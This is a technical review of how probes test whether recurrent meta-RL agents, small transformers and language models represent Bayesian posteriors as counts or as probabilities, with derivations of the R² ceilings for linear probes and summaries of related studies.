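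Both agents had 256 recurrent units of the simplest kind, which apply tanh to a weighted sum of the inputs and the previous state. Both then passed the memory through a narrow bottleneck layer, which had 8 units in the two-armed bandit tasks. In the predictive agent, the bottleneck gave the mean and variance of a few hidden variables, from which two small decoders predicted what came next. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence discouraged changes in this distribution from one step to the next, unless they improved the predictions.

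Besides the bandit with fixed arms, the tasks included dynamic bandits, in which each arm switched at random between two reward probabilities. In the Tiger task, an agent had to open one of two doors. One hid a treasure, with a reward of 10, and the other a tiger, with a penalty of 100. The agent could first listen for the tiger, at a penalty of 1, and what it heard was right 80% or 70% of the time. In a dynamic version, the tiger changed doors with a probability of 0.1 per step. The oracle bandit had ten ordinary arms, of which one gave a reward of 5 and the rest gave 1, and an eleventh arm whose small reward revealed which arm was best. In the last task, an agent steered a cart towards one of two hidden goals on a track.

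Kuo and colleagues ran the simulation test on both layers, with at least five training runs per agent. Unlike Mikulik and colleagues, they let the Bayes-optimal agent generate the episodes. The table gives state errors, multiplied by 100, for the symmetric version of the dynamic bandit and the Tiger tasks with 80% accuracy. The standard agent's error comes first and the predictive agent's second.

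| Task | Bayesian state | Network to Bayes, bottleneck | Bayes to network, bottleneck | Bayes to network, recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli bandit | four counts | 5.4 / 1.8 | 5.4 / 0.8 | 11.4 / 21.4 |
| Dynamic bandit | two probabilities | 0.2 / 0.2 | 2.4 / 1.1 | 10.3 / 4.9 |
| Tiger | one probability | 0.1 / 0.3 | 8.0 / 2.9 | 25.0 / 28.3 |
| Dynamic Tiger | one probability | 0.04 / 0.1 | 6.3 / 1.8 | 29.5 / 14.4 |
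| Oracle bandit | ten probabilities | 6.5 / 0.1 | 51.3 / 2.3 | 53.7 / 39.3 |
| Hidden-goal cart | one probability | 2.4 / 0.2 | 30.5 / 13.2 | 36.0 / 32.8 |

In the Bernoulli bandit, where the Bayesian state is the number of pulls and rewarded pulls of each arm, both agents earned close to the optimal return. However, the predictive agent's bottleneck matched the counts better, both when mapping from the bottleneck to the counts and when mapping from the counts to the bottleneck. In the dynamic bandit and the Tiger tasks, the Bayesian state was already easy to recover from the standard agent's bottleneck. The predictive agent's advantage there was in the reverse mapping, since its bottleneck contained less information that the posterior did not determine.

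The last column covers the recurrent layer, which is the actual memory state because the bottleneck is recomputed from it at each step. The predictive agent's advantage is much less consistent here. In the Bernoulli bandit, its recurrent layer was harder to reconstruct from the counts than the standard agent's, with an error of 21.4 against 11.4. Both recurrent layers still contained the counts, which the fitted map recovered with errors of 1.2 for the standard agent and 0.7 for the predictive one. Training on prediction gave the agent a compact summary in its bottleneck, but its recurrent layer also stored a good deal of other information.

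These errors also depend on the scale of the activations, because halving every activation divides the mean squared error by four. Mikulik and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling, but Kuo and colleagues do not mention rescaling in their description of the test. Some of the difference between two agents in the reverse direction, from counts to network, could therefore come from scale. The map from network to counts does not have this problem, because both agents have the same target.

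Kuo and colleagues removed parts of the predictive agent to see which mattered. Removing the penalty raised the error from bottleneck to counts in the Bernoulli bandit from 1.8 to 4.2, close to the standard agent's 5.4. In the oracle bandit, it raised the corresponding error from 0.1 to 24.4, but in the symmetric dynamic bandit it lowered the reverse error from 1.1 to 0.5. They also trained the memory on the reward signal as well as the predictions and concluded that this gave no further benefit, although it slightly lowered the two state errors in the Bernoulli bandit, from 1.8 to 1.2 and from 0.8 to 0.7.

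Bottleneck width explains little, because the standard agent's bottleneck was the same width. In the oracle bandit, the predictive agent did badly with one or two bottleneck units, but its errors were low at all larger sizes tested, up to 32.

A prediction objective plausibly helps because it penalizes errors that don't affect reward. Without the full posterior, an agent can often choose the right arm but cannot predict the reward well. The standard agent also failed to learn the best behaviour in two tasks. In the oracle bandit, it pulled the informative arm first but then used the information inconsistently. In the dynamic Tiger task with 70% accuracy, its return was below the optimum.

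Kuo and colleagues also tested agents trained on that Tiger task in a version with 80% accuracy. The predictive agent averaged −15.9 and the standard agent −25.6. They attribute the gap to the predictive agent's better representation, but the standard agent was already worse at the training task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the memory's form.

### Counts or probabilities

None of these experiments determines which coordinates the memory uses. If a fitted map can recover the counts from the memory state, a network with three hidden layers can also learn to recover the posterior mean and Beta total, because they can be computed from the counts. In the reverse direction, a map that starts from the mean and total can first convert them to counts. With a flexible enough map, the simulation test would therefore succeed for both counts and probabilities.

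The published results fit this argument. Mikulik and colleagues used the two Beta parameters as the Bayesian state for coins, and the mean and precision, which are not running sums, for normally distributed observations. The state error was low in nearly every task for both. Kuo and colleagues used counts for the fixed bandit and probabilities for the other tasks. The Tiger task with 80% accuracy has the same posterior as the two coins with biases of 0.8 and 0.2, except that sounds from the left and right replace heads and tails. A network that stored the difference between the two counts and one that stored the probability would both pass.

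A slightly lower error for one set of coordinates would not show which set the agent stores either, because squared errors in counts and in probabilities weight the same mistakes differently. Mistaking four heads for three, with one tail, changes the posterior mean by 0.048, while mistaking 13 heads for 12, with seven tails, changes it by only 0.017. Both mistakes have the same squared error in counts, but the first has about eight times the squared error in the posterior mean.

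Mutual information, another common measure, is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It cannot distinguish between coordinates at all. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) estimated the mutual information between a network's memory and the posterior over the hidden state of its environment. Five kinds of recurrent network learned to estimate the value of actions in mazes and in a hiking task with noisy position readings. The mutual information rose during training, and networks that reached higher mutual information also earned higher returns.

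The memory also lost information about parts of the posterior that did not matter for choosing actions, so training on reward can remove some surplus information. But applying an invertible map to either variable does not change their mutual information, so counts and any invertible description of the same posterior would give the same value.

Comparing two restricted probes, one for counts and one for probabilities, would be more informative, but no published study appears to have done this on a recurrent bandit agent. In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) used behaviour to study a closely related question. They gave an LSTM agent ten pulls on a bandit in which one arm always paid 1 and the other always paid 0. They erased a control agent's memory after every pull but told it, from the second pull on, which arm was the good one.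 The two agents learned at a similar rate, and both averaged a total reward of 9.5, as expected from one guess followed by nine correct pulls. Alver and Precup concluded that the first agent's memory carried a posterior over the two tasks. They found the same agreement between agents in a corridor with a goal at one end or the other.

That conclusion is reasonable, but this bandit could not have shown whether the agent stores counts or probabilities, because a single pull reveals the good arm and the posterior never changes after that. An agent could act perfectly by storing the posterior, the name of the arm or a tally of rewards.

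An agent could also store each arm's average reward and number of pulls. *RL³* (2023), which gives a recurrent agent value estimates from an ordinary learning algorithm as additional inputs, includes a proof that these two numbers determine the posterior in a Bernoulli bandit with a known prior. For an arm with three rewards in four pulls, they are 0.75 and 4, while the success and failure counts are 3 and 1, and the posterior mean and total under a flat prior are 2/3 and 6.

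### Linear read-outs from a changing coin

The closest evidence on coordinates comes from a prediction task. In *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, Foucault, Meyniel and Ostojic (2021) trained networks on sequences of zeros and ones in which the probability of a one occasionally jumped to a new value. The networks were GRUs (gated recurrent units), a simpler relative of the LSTM, with only 11 units. Across 20 training runs, they reached 99% of optimal performance, on a scale where chance is 0%.

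Foucault and colleagues then fitted linear probes, including one for the precision of the estimate, which they defined as the negative logarithm of the posterior's standard deviation. For a fixed coin with a flat prior, this would be 1.45 after one head and 1.73 after three heads and a tail. Although training had rewarded only accurate predictions, the probe's estimates had a median correlation of 0.82 with the exact values. The square of that correlation is 0.67, so about a third of the variance was unexplained.

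In a second task, the probability of a one depended on the previous observation, so there were two hidden probabilities to track. Linear probes recovered the log-odds of both estimates with a correlation of 0.97, and their log precisions with correlations of 0.77 and 0.76. The probes recovered both estimates even though only one was relevant to the prediction at each step. The way the network computes its output could explain only the relevant one, because many networks pass a weighted sum through a logistic function, which makes the log-odds of the current prediction linearly readable by construction.

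Foucault and colleagues also altered the memory to change the decoded precision while keeping the current prediction the same. When they lowered the precision, the network gave the next observation more weight, as Bayesian updating requires. This result is stronger than decoding alone because it shows that the memory contained a usable form of confidence in addition to the prediction.

Foucault and colleagues did not probe for counts, so these experiments don't show whether counts would have been easier to read. Total counts would also be a poor target in this task because the bias can jump. Recent observations therefore matter more than old ones, and the totals are no longer a sufficient statistic.

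Prediction and precision were more closely entangled in networks without gates. The mutual information between the two was 5.2, compared with 0.7 in the GRUs and 0.6 in the optimal agent, and changing the decoded precision no longer had the expected effect. Whether a memory stores confidence separately, and in what form, may therefore depend on what its units can easily compute.

### How an LSTM cell keeps a tally

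LSTM cells are well suited to counting. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, derive this from the rule that updates a cell:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × c̃ₜ,

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ).

Here c is the cell value and h is the hidden value. The forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed change c̃ lies between −1 and 1. The network computes all four from the current input and the previous hidden values.

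To count heads, a cell needs f to stay at 1, so that it keeps its old value. After a head, i and c̃ are also 1, and the cell adds 1. After a tail, i is 0 and the value stays the same. For the sequence heads, heads, tails, heads, the value goes 1, 2, 2, 3. A second cell that counts tails goes 0, 0, 1, 1, so the two cells together store both counts. A single cell that adds 1 after a head and subtracts 1 after a tail stores the difference instead. All the gates are at the ends of their range, where the functions that compute them are flat. Small errors in the weights therefore have little effect, and Weiss and colleagues argue that training can reach and maintain such settings relatively easily.

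The hidden value may be a poor measure of the tally because it levels off as the count grows. With steps of 1 and an open output gate, it is 0.995 after three heads and 0.999 after four. A probe of the hidden values alone could therefore miss counts that are present in the cell values, so a tester should record both, as Mikulik and colleagues did. A network can avoid this by counting in smaller steps. With steps of 0.05, twenty heads bring the cell value to 1 and the hidden value to 0.76.

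To see whether training finds this solution, Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, using up to 100 of each letter. The LSTM remained accurate up to 256, and a plot of its cell values showed an explicit counter. Beyond that it drifted, because its gates were not quite at their limits. A cell that adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b slowly accumulates an error. The GRU began to accept strings with one b too many at 39 a's, well within its training range. The LSTM classified all of 1,000 random test strings correctly, and the GRU classified 87% of them correctly.

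### Why a GRU's bounded state makes counting harder

A GRU unit has no separate cell value. It replaces its state with a weighted average of the old state and a proposal:

hₜ = zₜ × hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) × h̃ₜ.

The gate z lies between 0 and 1 and the proposal h̃ between −1 and 1, so the state always stays between −1 and 1. To add exactly 0.05 after each head with a proposal of 1, the unit needs 1 − z to be 0.05 when the state is 0, 0.1 when it is 0.5 and 0.5 when it is 0.9. The gate therefore has to take a precise intermediate value that changes with the tally. Weiss and colleagues regard such solutions as much harder to find and to keep stable.

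A fixed gate is easier to learn, but it compresses the count. If z is 0.9 after heads and 1 after tails, the state h after n heads is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. It rises by 0.10 with the first head and by 0.01 with the twentieth, when it reaches 0.88. A nonlinear probe could still recover the count, since n = log(1 − h)/log 0.9. If every number of heads from 0 to 20 were equally likely, a linear probe on this one unit would reach an R² of 0.93, with a typical error of 1.6 heads. Combining several units with different gates could reduce that error. Weiss and colleagues describe a similar mechanism, in which the unit divides its state by a constant for each symbol.

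The simple tanh units in Kuo and colleagues' agents have the same bounded range and no gate to protect a stored value. If a unit feeds its state back with a weight of 1 and receives no other input, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.46 at the next time step. Such a network can count approximately over a limited range by using small increments, but a single unit is unlikely to hold an exact, lasting count.

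Later work supports the distinction between LSTMs and GRUs. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) tested recurrent networks on more counting languages. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes that GRUs seem to lack the LSTM's counting behaviour, although practitioners often treat the two as interchangeable. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that GRUs with finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states.

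These limits apply to unbounded counting, which the coin and bandit tasks do not need. A finite automaton with 231 states can make Bayes-optimal predictions for 20 flips, so the theorem does not rule out a Bayes-optimal GRU. The architecture matters more for the form the memory takes and for performance on episodes longer than those in training.

Counting errors also matter less in the prediction task than in recognising strings, where a single miscount gives a wrong answer. Missing the first head makes a predictor output 1/2 instead of 2/3, which adds 0.057 to the expected loss on the next flip. Missing one head when the true counts are ten heads and nine tails changes the prediction from 11/21 to 1/2, which adds only about 0.001. Even an LSTM that counts by addition may therefore learn to count only approximately towards the end of an episode.

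## Why a probe for probabilities can miss a posterior stored as counts

Suppose a network's memory state consists of two numbers, the counts of heads and tails, and the coin's prior is flat. The memory then determines the whole posterior. A tester who doesn't know this fits a linear probe for the posterior mean, because that is what the network outputs. With no tails, the mean is 1/2 after zero heads, 2/3 after one and 3/4 after two. The first head raises it by 1/6 and the second by 1/12. A linear probe adds the same amount for every head, so it can't match all three values, however many episodes the tester collects.

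### The highest R² a linear probe can reach

Let h and t be the counts, n = h + t the number of flips and d = h − t the difference. Under a flat prior, the posterior mean m satisfies

m − 1/2 = (h + 1)/(n + 2) − 1/2 = d/(2(n + 2)).

Swapping heads and tails reverses the sign of both sides, and the task treats the two outcomes alike. The best linear fit must therefore have the same symmetry, so it can only take the form 1/2 + b × d. This fit gives the number of flips no weight of its own, although the correct slope depends on it.

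After n flips under a flat prior, every number of heads from 0 to n is equally likely. The averages needed for the fit at step n are

- average of d²: n(n + 2)/3,
- average of (m − 1/2)²: n/(12(n + 2)),
- average of d × (m − 1/2): n/6.

For a fit with a single slope, R² is the square of the third quantity divided by the product of the other two. If the tester pools all steps of an episode, each quantity becomes a sum over steps, the constants cancel, and

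R² = (Σn)² / (Σn(n + 2) × Σn/(n + 2)).

For steps 1 to 20, this is 210²/(3290 × 15.62), or 0.86. For a long episode of T flips, the sums approach T²/2, T³/3 and T, so R² tends to (1/4)/(1/3), or 0.75.

| Flips per episode | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest R² for the mean | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The probe predicts probabilities poorly even though its R² is 0.86. Its best slope for 20 flips is 0.032, so it gives 0.53 after a single head, where the true mean is 0.67. After 20 heads in a row it gives 1.14, which is too large to be a probability. Its typical error is about 0.10. A probe for the number of heads, using the same memory, has an R² of 1.

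The ceiling also depends on which steps the tester includes. Most of the curvature comes from the first few flips, so the ceiling rises to 0.97 if the tester uses only steps 10 to 20. Two studies of the same network could report quite different values for the same target.

### One step at a time

The problem disappears at any single step, because the number of flips, n, is fixed. The mean is then h/(n + 2) + 1/(n + 2), which is a straight line in h with a slope of 1/3 after one flip and 1/22 after 20. A tester who fits a separate probe at each step will therefore recover the mean exactly from the counts.

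Fitting a separate probe at each step is different from fitting one pooled probe and scoring it at each step. The pooled probe for 20 flips has an R² of 0.35 after one flip, 0.62 after four, nearly 1 after 14 and 0.84 after 20, because its slope is too shallow early in the episode and too steep at the end. Its squared correlation with the true mean is 1 at every step, since correlation ignores the slope. A tester should therefore check whether a published score is an R² or a squared correlation.

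At a fixed step, the number of heads, the proportion of heads and the posterior mean are all linear functions of one another, so a linear probe that recovers one recovers the others. Separate probes for each step can therefore show that the network tracks the coin's bias, but not which of these quantities it stores. Only a comparison across steps can distinguish them.

In a bandit, fixing the step is not enough, because the number of pulls of a given arm still varies between episodes. Suppose the tester assigns arm A two of the first 20 pulls in half of the episodes and 18 in the other half. The formula above still applies with averages over these two cases, and the highest possible R² for arm A's mean is 0.78. The tester would have to group the data by the number of pulls of that arm. A trained agent also pulls good arms more often, which changes the distribution of rewards at each number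 of pulls. It is simplest to compute the ceiling directly by fitting the same linear probe to the true counts from the agent's episodes.

### The precedent of Othello-GPT

The choice of the probe's target changed the conclusion about a network called Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the earlier moves. They then probed its activations for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%. Li and colleagues inferred that if the network represented the board, the representation had no simple linear form.

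In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network using the labels "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of black and white. Linear probes were right on 99.6% of squares with these labels, up from 75% with the old ones. Nonlinear probes had reached 98.7% with the old labels. Moving the activations along the directions the new linear probes found also changed the predicted moves. Measured against the altered board, the predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position after such an edit, compared with 2.72 without it.

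The colour of a disc depends on whose disc it is and on whether the move number is odd or even. A single linear probe cannot recover the colour across all moves, because the relation between owner and colour reverses every turn. At any one move number the relation is fixed, so a separate linear probe for each move number should recover the colour too. The posterior mean has the same structure, with the number of flips in place of the move number.

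### A softmax output can reverse the result

A tester may prefer to decode the whole posterior over a grid of possible biases θ₁, θ₂ and so on, rather than only its mean. If the memory holds counts, the result then depends on the probe's output function.

By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior probability of θᵢ is

log pᵢ = h × log θᵢ + t × log(1 − θᵢ) + log(prior of θᵢ) − log Z.

The first two terms are a weighted sum of the counts, and the third is a constant. The last term, log Z, makes the probabilities sum to one. It depends nonlinearly on the counts but is the same for every bias on the grid. Softmax turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, so it supplies this term automatically. A linear probe with a softmax output therefore recovers the grid posterior exactly if its weights are log θᵢ for heads and log(1 − θᵢ) for tails.

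The table works this out for three heads and one tail, with three equally likely biases.

| Bias | Weight on heads | Weight on tails | Score at (3, 1) | Probability after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −1.39 | −0.29 | −4.45 | 0.07 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −2.77 | 0.35 |
| 3/4 | −0.29 | −1.39 | −2.25 | 0.59 |

The weights are the same at every step, so the tester can pool data from the whole episode. The tester can then compute the posterior mean by averaging the biases, weighted by their decoded probabilities. The accuracy of this mean depends on the grid.

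A linear probe with a softmax output can recover the posterior from stored counts, but a plain linear probe fails because the probabilities are nonlinear functions of the counts. If the memory instead stores the grid probabilities, the plain probe works because it only has to copy them, while the softmax probe fails because it needs their logarithms, which are not linear in the probabilities. A tester who tried only one of these probes could conclude that one network represents the posterior and the other does not, although both determine it completely.

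The two coins with biases of 0.8 and 0.2 are the simplest case. As the number of heads minus the number of tails goes from 0 to 3, the posterior probability of the 0.8 coin rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.94 and 0.98. These values level off quickly, so a plain linear probe fits them badly. Their log-odds rise by log 4 at each step, so a probe with a logistic output (the two-option softmax) fits them exactly.

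The logistic output does not give the same exact result for the posterior mean under a flat prior, because the log-odds of that mean, log(h + 1) − log(t + 1), are not linear in the counts. For zero, one and two heads with no tails, they are 0, 0.69 and 1.10, so the steps are still unequal. At a single step, a linear fit from the counts to these log-odds has an R² of 0.997 after four flips and 0.97 after 20, so the curvature is mild except near the extremes.

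The softmax result extends to every exponential family, because the log-likelihood is a weighted sum of the sufficient statistic and the number of observations. For example, if the observations are normally distributed with a known variance, a softmax probe can recover the grid posterior from their running sum and their number.

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) makes a related argument that language models' representations linearly encode the logarithms of posteriors over the concepts behind a text. One condition of this argument is that the context leaves almost no uncertainty about those concepts. A coin's bias is still quite uncertain after 20 flips, so the argument doesn't cover the task here. The calculation from Bayes' rule doesn't require this condition.

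### Transformers trained on coins and other repeated draws

In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) trained small transformers on sequences with a hidden parameter and then probed them. A transformer has no recurrent memory because it can attend to all earlier observations, but its activations at the latest position serve a similar purpose. Zhang and colleagues argue that these activations should contain a sufficient statistic if the network predicts perfectly.

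Zhang and colleagues used three transformers, each with three layers and activations of 128 numbers. One was trained on coin flips with a Beta(2, 8) prior, another on exponentially distributed numbers, and the third on normally distributed numbers whose mean and precision were both unknown. Each training set had 10,000 sequences of 500 observations. They used 3,000 further sequences to fit the probes and 1,000 to test them.

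Linear probes on the last position recovered the proportion of heads, the mean of the exponential observations, and the mean and precision of the normal observations. Zhang and colleagues also tested the probes on sequences from different priors, such as Beta(8, 2) for the coin, which makes most biases high rather than low. They reported that the probes still worked well.

These results show that the activations contain the information in the posterior, but they do not show whether the coin network stores counts or probabilities. Every sequence had 500 flips and the probe read the last position, so the posterior mean was always (heads + 2)/510. This is a linear function of the number of heads, so a linear probe could not distinguish the two.

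Zhang and colleagues also probed for the first four moments of the posterior, which describe its centre, spread and shape. For the normal distribution, a linear probe estimated the higher moments less accurately, and a probe with one hidden layer did better. We would expect this if the network stored a simple summary of the data. In the coin example, for a fixed number of flips, the second moment of the posterior is a quadratic function of the number of heads, the third is cubic and the fourth is of degree four. A linear probe can only approximate these curves, while a probe with a hidden layer can fit them more closely. The improvement shows that the linear probe limited accuracy on the higher moments, but it doesn't show whether the network ever computes them.

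The paper describes the probe as a linear layer with a softmax. A softmax suits targets that are probability distributions, such as a posterior over a list of hypotheses. Its outputs lie between 0 and 1, so it can't generally match a target such as the mean of normally distributed numbers. The probes for means and moments presumably had plain linear outputs. The difference matters for a replication, as the grid example above shows.

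An activation vector of 128 numbers could also hold the raw observations, and a probe could compute the mean from them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the activations at the tenth position in the normal task. A probe recovered the mean and standard deviation of the first ten observations well. Probes for the individual observations recovered the tenth almost perfectly, but recovered the other nine only with a lot of noise. They conclude that the network had mostly not memorized the sequence. A linear probe could miss a nonlinear code for the earlier observations, so the test rules out only an easily readable copy.

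The mean of ten numbers gives some information about each of them, so the remaining correlation for the other nine observations is not evidence of memorization either. For a coin with a flat prior, the counts after n flips are enough to predict each flip with an R² of (n + 2)/(3n), which is 0.40 after ten flips. A tester who repeats the memorization test on coins should compare the probe's score with this value, not zero.

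### Counts and frequencies in two language models

The most direct comparison between the two kinds of target comes from language models that learned from ordinary text. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025, revised 2026), Chlon, Khamis and colleagues gave sequences made up of two symbols to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta. They used ridge probes, which are linear probes with a penalty on large weights, on 150 or 300 prompts of 100 symbols each. They kept a quarter of the data for testing and reported results from the best layer.

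| Target | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Count and position together | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Empirical frequency | 0.904 | 0.779 |
| "Pseudo-count" | 0.926 | 0.801 |

The empirical frequency is the count divided by the position, without any contribution from a prior. Chlon and colleagues do not define the pseudo-count in this comparison. In Bayesian statistics the word usually means the prior's contribution to a count, such as the 1 that a flat prior adds to the number of heads. If the target were the count plus such a constant, a linear probe would recover it exactly as well as the count, and the R² would be close to 0.9998. The reported values are instead slightly above those for the frequency. Their appendix discusses pseudo-counts together with the formula

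(α₀ + S)/(α₀ + β₀ + t),

where S is the count, t is the position, and α₀ and β₀ are the prior's contributions. This is the posterior mean, or a smoothed frequency, and it is probably what the column measures. The column should therefore not be cited as evidence that the models store the parameters of a Beta distribution.

A gap between counts and frequencies can appear even when a model's counts are perfect. If a memory holds only the exact count and position, a linear probe can reach at most 0.72 for the frequency and 0.79 for the posterior mean, assuming uniformly distributed biases and pooling all 100 positions. The frequency is the harder target because it is always 0 or 1 after a single flip. The values for Llama are close to these ceilings, although the comparison is rough because Chlon and colleagues may have drawn their biases differently. The values are therefore no reason to think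 that Llama has lost track of the frequency.

The values for Qwen are well above the ceilings, so its activations must contain more than a linear copy of the count and position. They could also contain an approximate frequency, or a mixture of nonlinear functions of the count and position that a linear probe can combine. A layer in a model of this size has thousands of activations, enough to hold both.

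The near-perfect R² for counts is somewhat surprising in a transformer. An attention head computes a weighted average over earlier positions, and the average of a sequence of zeros and ones is a frequency. To get a count, the network has to combine that average with the position or use another mechanism. Counts are easier for a recurrent network, since an LSTM cell can add. The transformer result therefore gives some reason to expect counts in recurrent agents too, although language models learn from varied text that includes many tasks requiring counting, and the coin task alone gives no such incentive.

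Chlon and colleagues also appended a symbol and measured how the decoded counts changed. In a task with three symbols, at layer 3 of Qwen2.5-7B, each symbol raised its own decoded count by 0.99 to 1.02 and changed the other two by at most 0.02. Any probe that decodes the counts accurately will show these increments, because the true count of the appended symbol rises by 1. The measurement therefore confirms that the probe is accurate over single steps, but it is weak evidence about how the network arrives at its counts, whether by addition or otherwise. Chlon and colleagues used activation patching to test separately whether the predictions depend on the decoded statistic.

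### The layer that the probe reads

A logistic output makes the log-odds of the network's prediction a linear function of the last layer, as it did for the GRUs that tracked a changing coin. If the network predicts nearly optimally, a linear probe on that layer will recover the exact Bayesian log-odds almost perfectly. The architecture guarantees this result for any well-trained network, so it is not evidence about the form of the memory.

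A probe of the last layer may also miss the counts because that layer may not need them. One head and three heads with one tail require the same output, so a layer used only for the current prediction can treat them alike. In a transformer, or in a recurrent network with further layers between the memory and the output, the counts may exist only in earlier layers. In an LSTM whose output is a weighted sum of its hidden values, the hidden values must encode the log-odds linearly, but the cell values may contain plain counts. Probing the hidden and cell values separately could show this difference.

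A network can also get from counts to a prediction without dividing, by using log-odds. Under a flat prior, the log-odds of heads are log(h + 1) − log(t + 1), where h and t are the numbers of heads and tails seen so far. Each term rises quickly at first and then more slowly. The hidden value of an LSTM cell that counts heads has a similar shape, because the cell passes its tally through tanh. A weighted sum of several such cells with different step sizes could approximate the logarithm, and the logistic output would convert the log-odds to a probability. Such a network would predict almost optimally, although the posterior mean never appeared as a linear feature before the output.

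Several forms can be present at once in a language model. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models sequences from hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and influences each symbol. Linear probes decoded the posterior over the hidden states, the next-symbol probabilities, and the logarithms of those probabilities with similar R².

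The linear probes' success was expected for the next-symbol probabilities, which are weighted sums of the posterior probabilities of the hidden states, but not for their logarithms, which no linear map can produce from the posterior. Balcells and colleagues therefore tested whether the models compute the logarithms from the posterior. They shifted the activations of one layer towards a different posterior and applied the original probes to later layers. When the shift came after roughly the first third of the network, later layers in most cases contained the logarithms that matched the new posterior. When it came earlier, the original values tended to return. The results were weaker or different in the Gemma models. Overall, the results suggest that the models compute the posterior first and then the log-probabilities needed for the output.

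Before interpreting a probe for the posterior, Balcells and colleagues also fitted a second linear probe that predicted the posterior from the exact next-symbol probabilities alone. The first probe is evidence that the network represents more than its output only to the extent that its R² exceeds the second probe's. In one family of their hidden Markov models, the posterior and the next-symbol probabilities are linear functions of each other, so the second probe's R² is 1 and no linear probe can separate them. The comparison applies directly to coins, where the two quantities are also linear functions of each other at a fixed step.

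### Probes that remain stable under changes of coordinates

The choice of probe needs a justification if the outcome depends so much on it. Testers often prefer linear probes because such probes are too simple to solve the task on their own. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) derives a stricter criterion from the fact that a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary.

Suppose two networks always give the same output scores, and each computes them as a weighted sum of its last layer. Lee and Kondor prove that, under certain conditions, one network's last layer is an invertible linear function of the other's. If the readout also has a constant term, the function can include a shift, which makes it affine. A property that can be found with a probe in one network should then be findable in the other with the same kind of probe, so the set of allowed probes must stay the same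 under every invertible affine map of the activations.

Many sets of functions meet this requirement, including the set of all continuous functions, which is far too flexible for a probe. Lee and Kondor also require the set to be a linear space of finite dimension, so that a probe has a limited number of adjustable coefficients. They prove that the only sets meeting both requirements are the polynomials up to a fixed degree. Degree one gives linear probes, and degree two gives quadratic probes.

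Quadratic probes can find relations that linear probes miss. In one of Lee and Kondor's tests, activations of 64 numbers contained two hidden signs, and the target was whether the signs were equal. Linear probes stayed at chance, with an accuracy of 0.501, while quadratic probes reached 1.000. Another test restricted a quadratic probe to 50 selected terms to save coefficients, which does not meet the criterion. After a random change of coordinates, with the same 50 positions retained, its R² fell to −18.3. The full quadratic probe, converted to the new coordinates, gave the same scores as before, up to rounding error.

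The theorem about equal outputs is seriously limited for coin and bandit agents because it requires the readout to have at least as many independent outputs as the last layer has dimensions. Language models meet this condition easily because their vocabularies have many thousands of tokens. A coin predictor has one or two outputs and perhaps 32 hidden values, so equal outputs fix only the direction that carries the log-odds. Two optimal coin predictors may differ in all other directions by more than an affine map. Lee and Kondor note that deeper layers may have other symmetries, which could allow richer probes.

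The criterion still helps decide what a linear probe can be expected to distinguish. The counts, the Beta parameters, and the number of heads together with the number of flips are affine functions of one another, so a linear probe treats them as the same representation. The pair made up of the posterior mean and the Beta total is related to the counts by an invertible map that is not affine. Linear probes are not stable under that map, so they can distinguish the two representations. The criterion does not determine the output function, because a softmax probe has linear scores and is as stable as a plain linear one.

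The next table compares the highest possible R² for two memories, pooled over 20 flips with a flat prior. One memory holds the two counts, and the other holds the posterior mean and the Beta total.

| Memory | Target | Linear probe | Quadratic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | number of heads | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Counts | posterior mean | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Mean and total | number of heads | 0.91 | 1.00 |
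| Mean and total | posterior mean | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A linear probe scores perfectly on each memory's own coordinates and clearly lower on the other memory's. Using a quadratic probe removes most of this difference. It recovers the number of heads exactly, because that number is the mean times the total, minus 1, which is a polynomial of degree two. The mean is a ratio of counts, which no polynomial matches for all numbers of flips, but a quadratic one comes close across 20 flips.

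A more flexible probe is therefore better for testing whether the memory contains the posterior, while linear probes for both targets are better for finding its coordinates. A real memory state has dozens or hundreds of units, many of them curved functions of the counts, and a linear probe can combine these to exceed the ceilings in the table. If the linear probes for both targets reach an R² close to 1, the comparison cannot identify a single set of coordinates, and the network may hold both.

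## Getting from decoded counts back to the posterior

A tester who has decoded the counts still has to turn them into a posterior and check the result against the exact calculation and the network's own output. For a coin with a Beta(a, b) prior, the procedure is:

1. Fit one linear probe for the number of heads and one for the number of tails, pooling all steps of the episode.
2. Apply both probes to memory states from held-out episodes. Call the results ĥ and t̂.
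3. Add the prior's parameters to form the decoded posterior, Beta(ĥ + a, t̂ + b).
4. Compare it with the exact posterior, Beta(h + a, t + b).
5. Compare its mean with the network's prediction at the same step.

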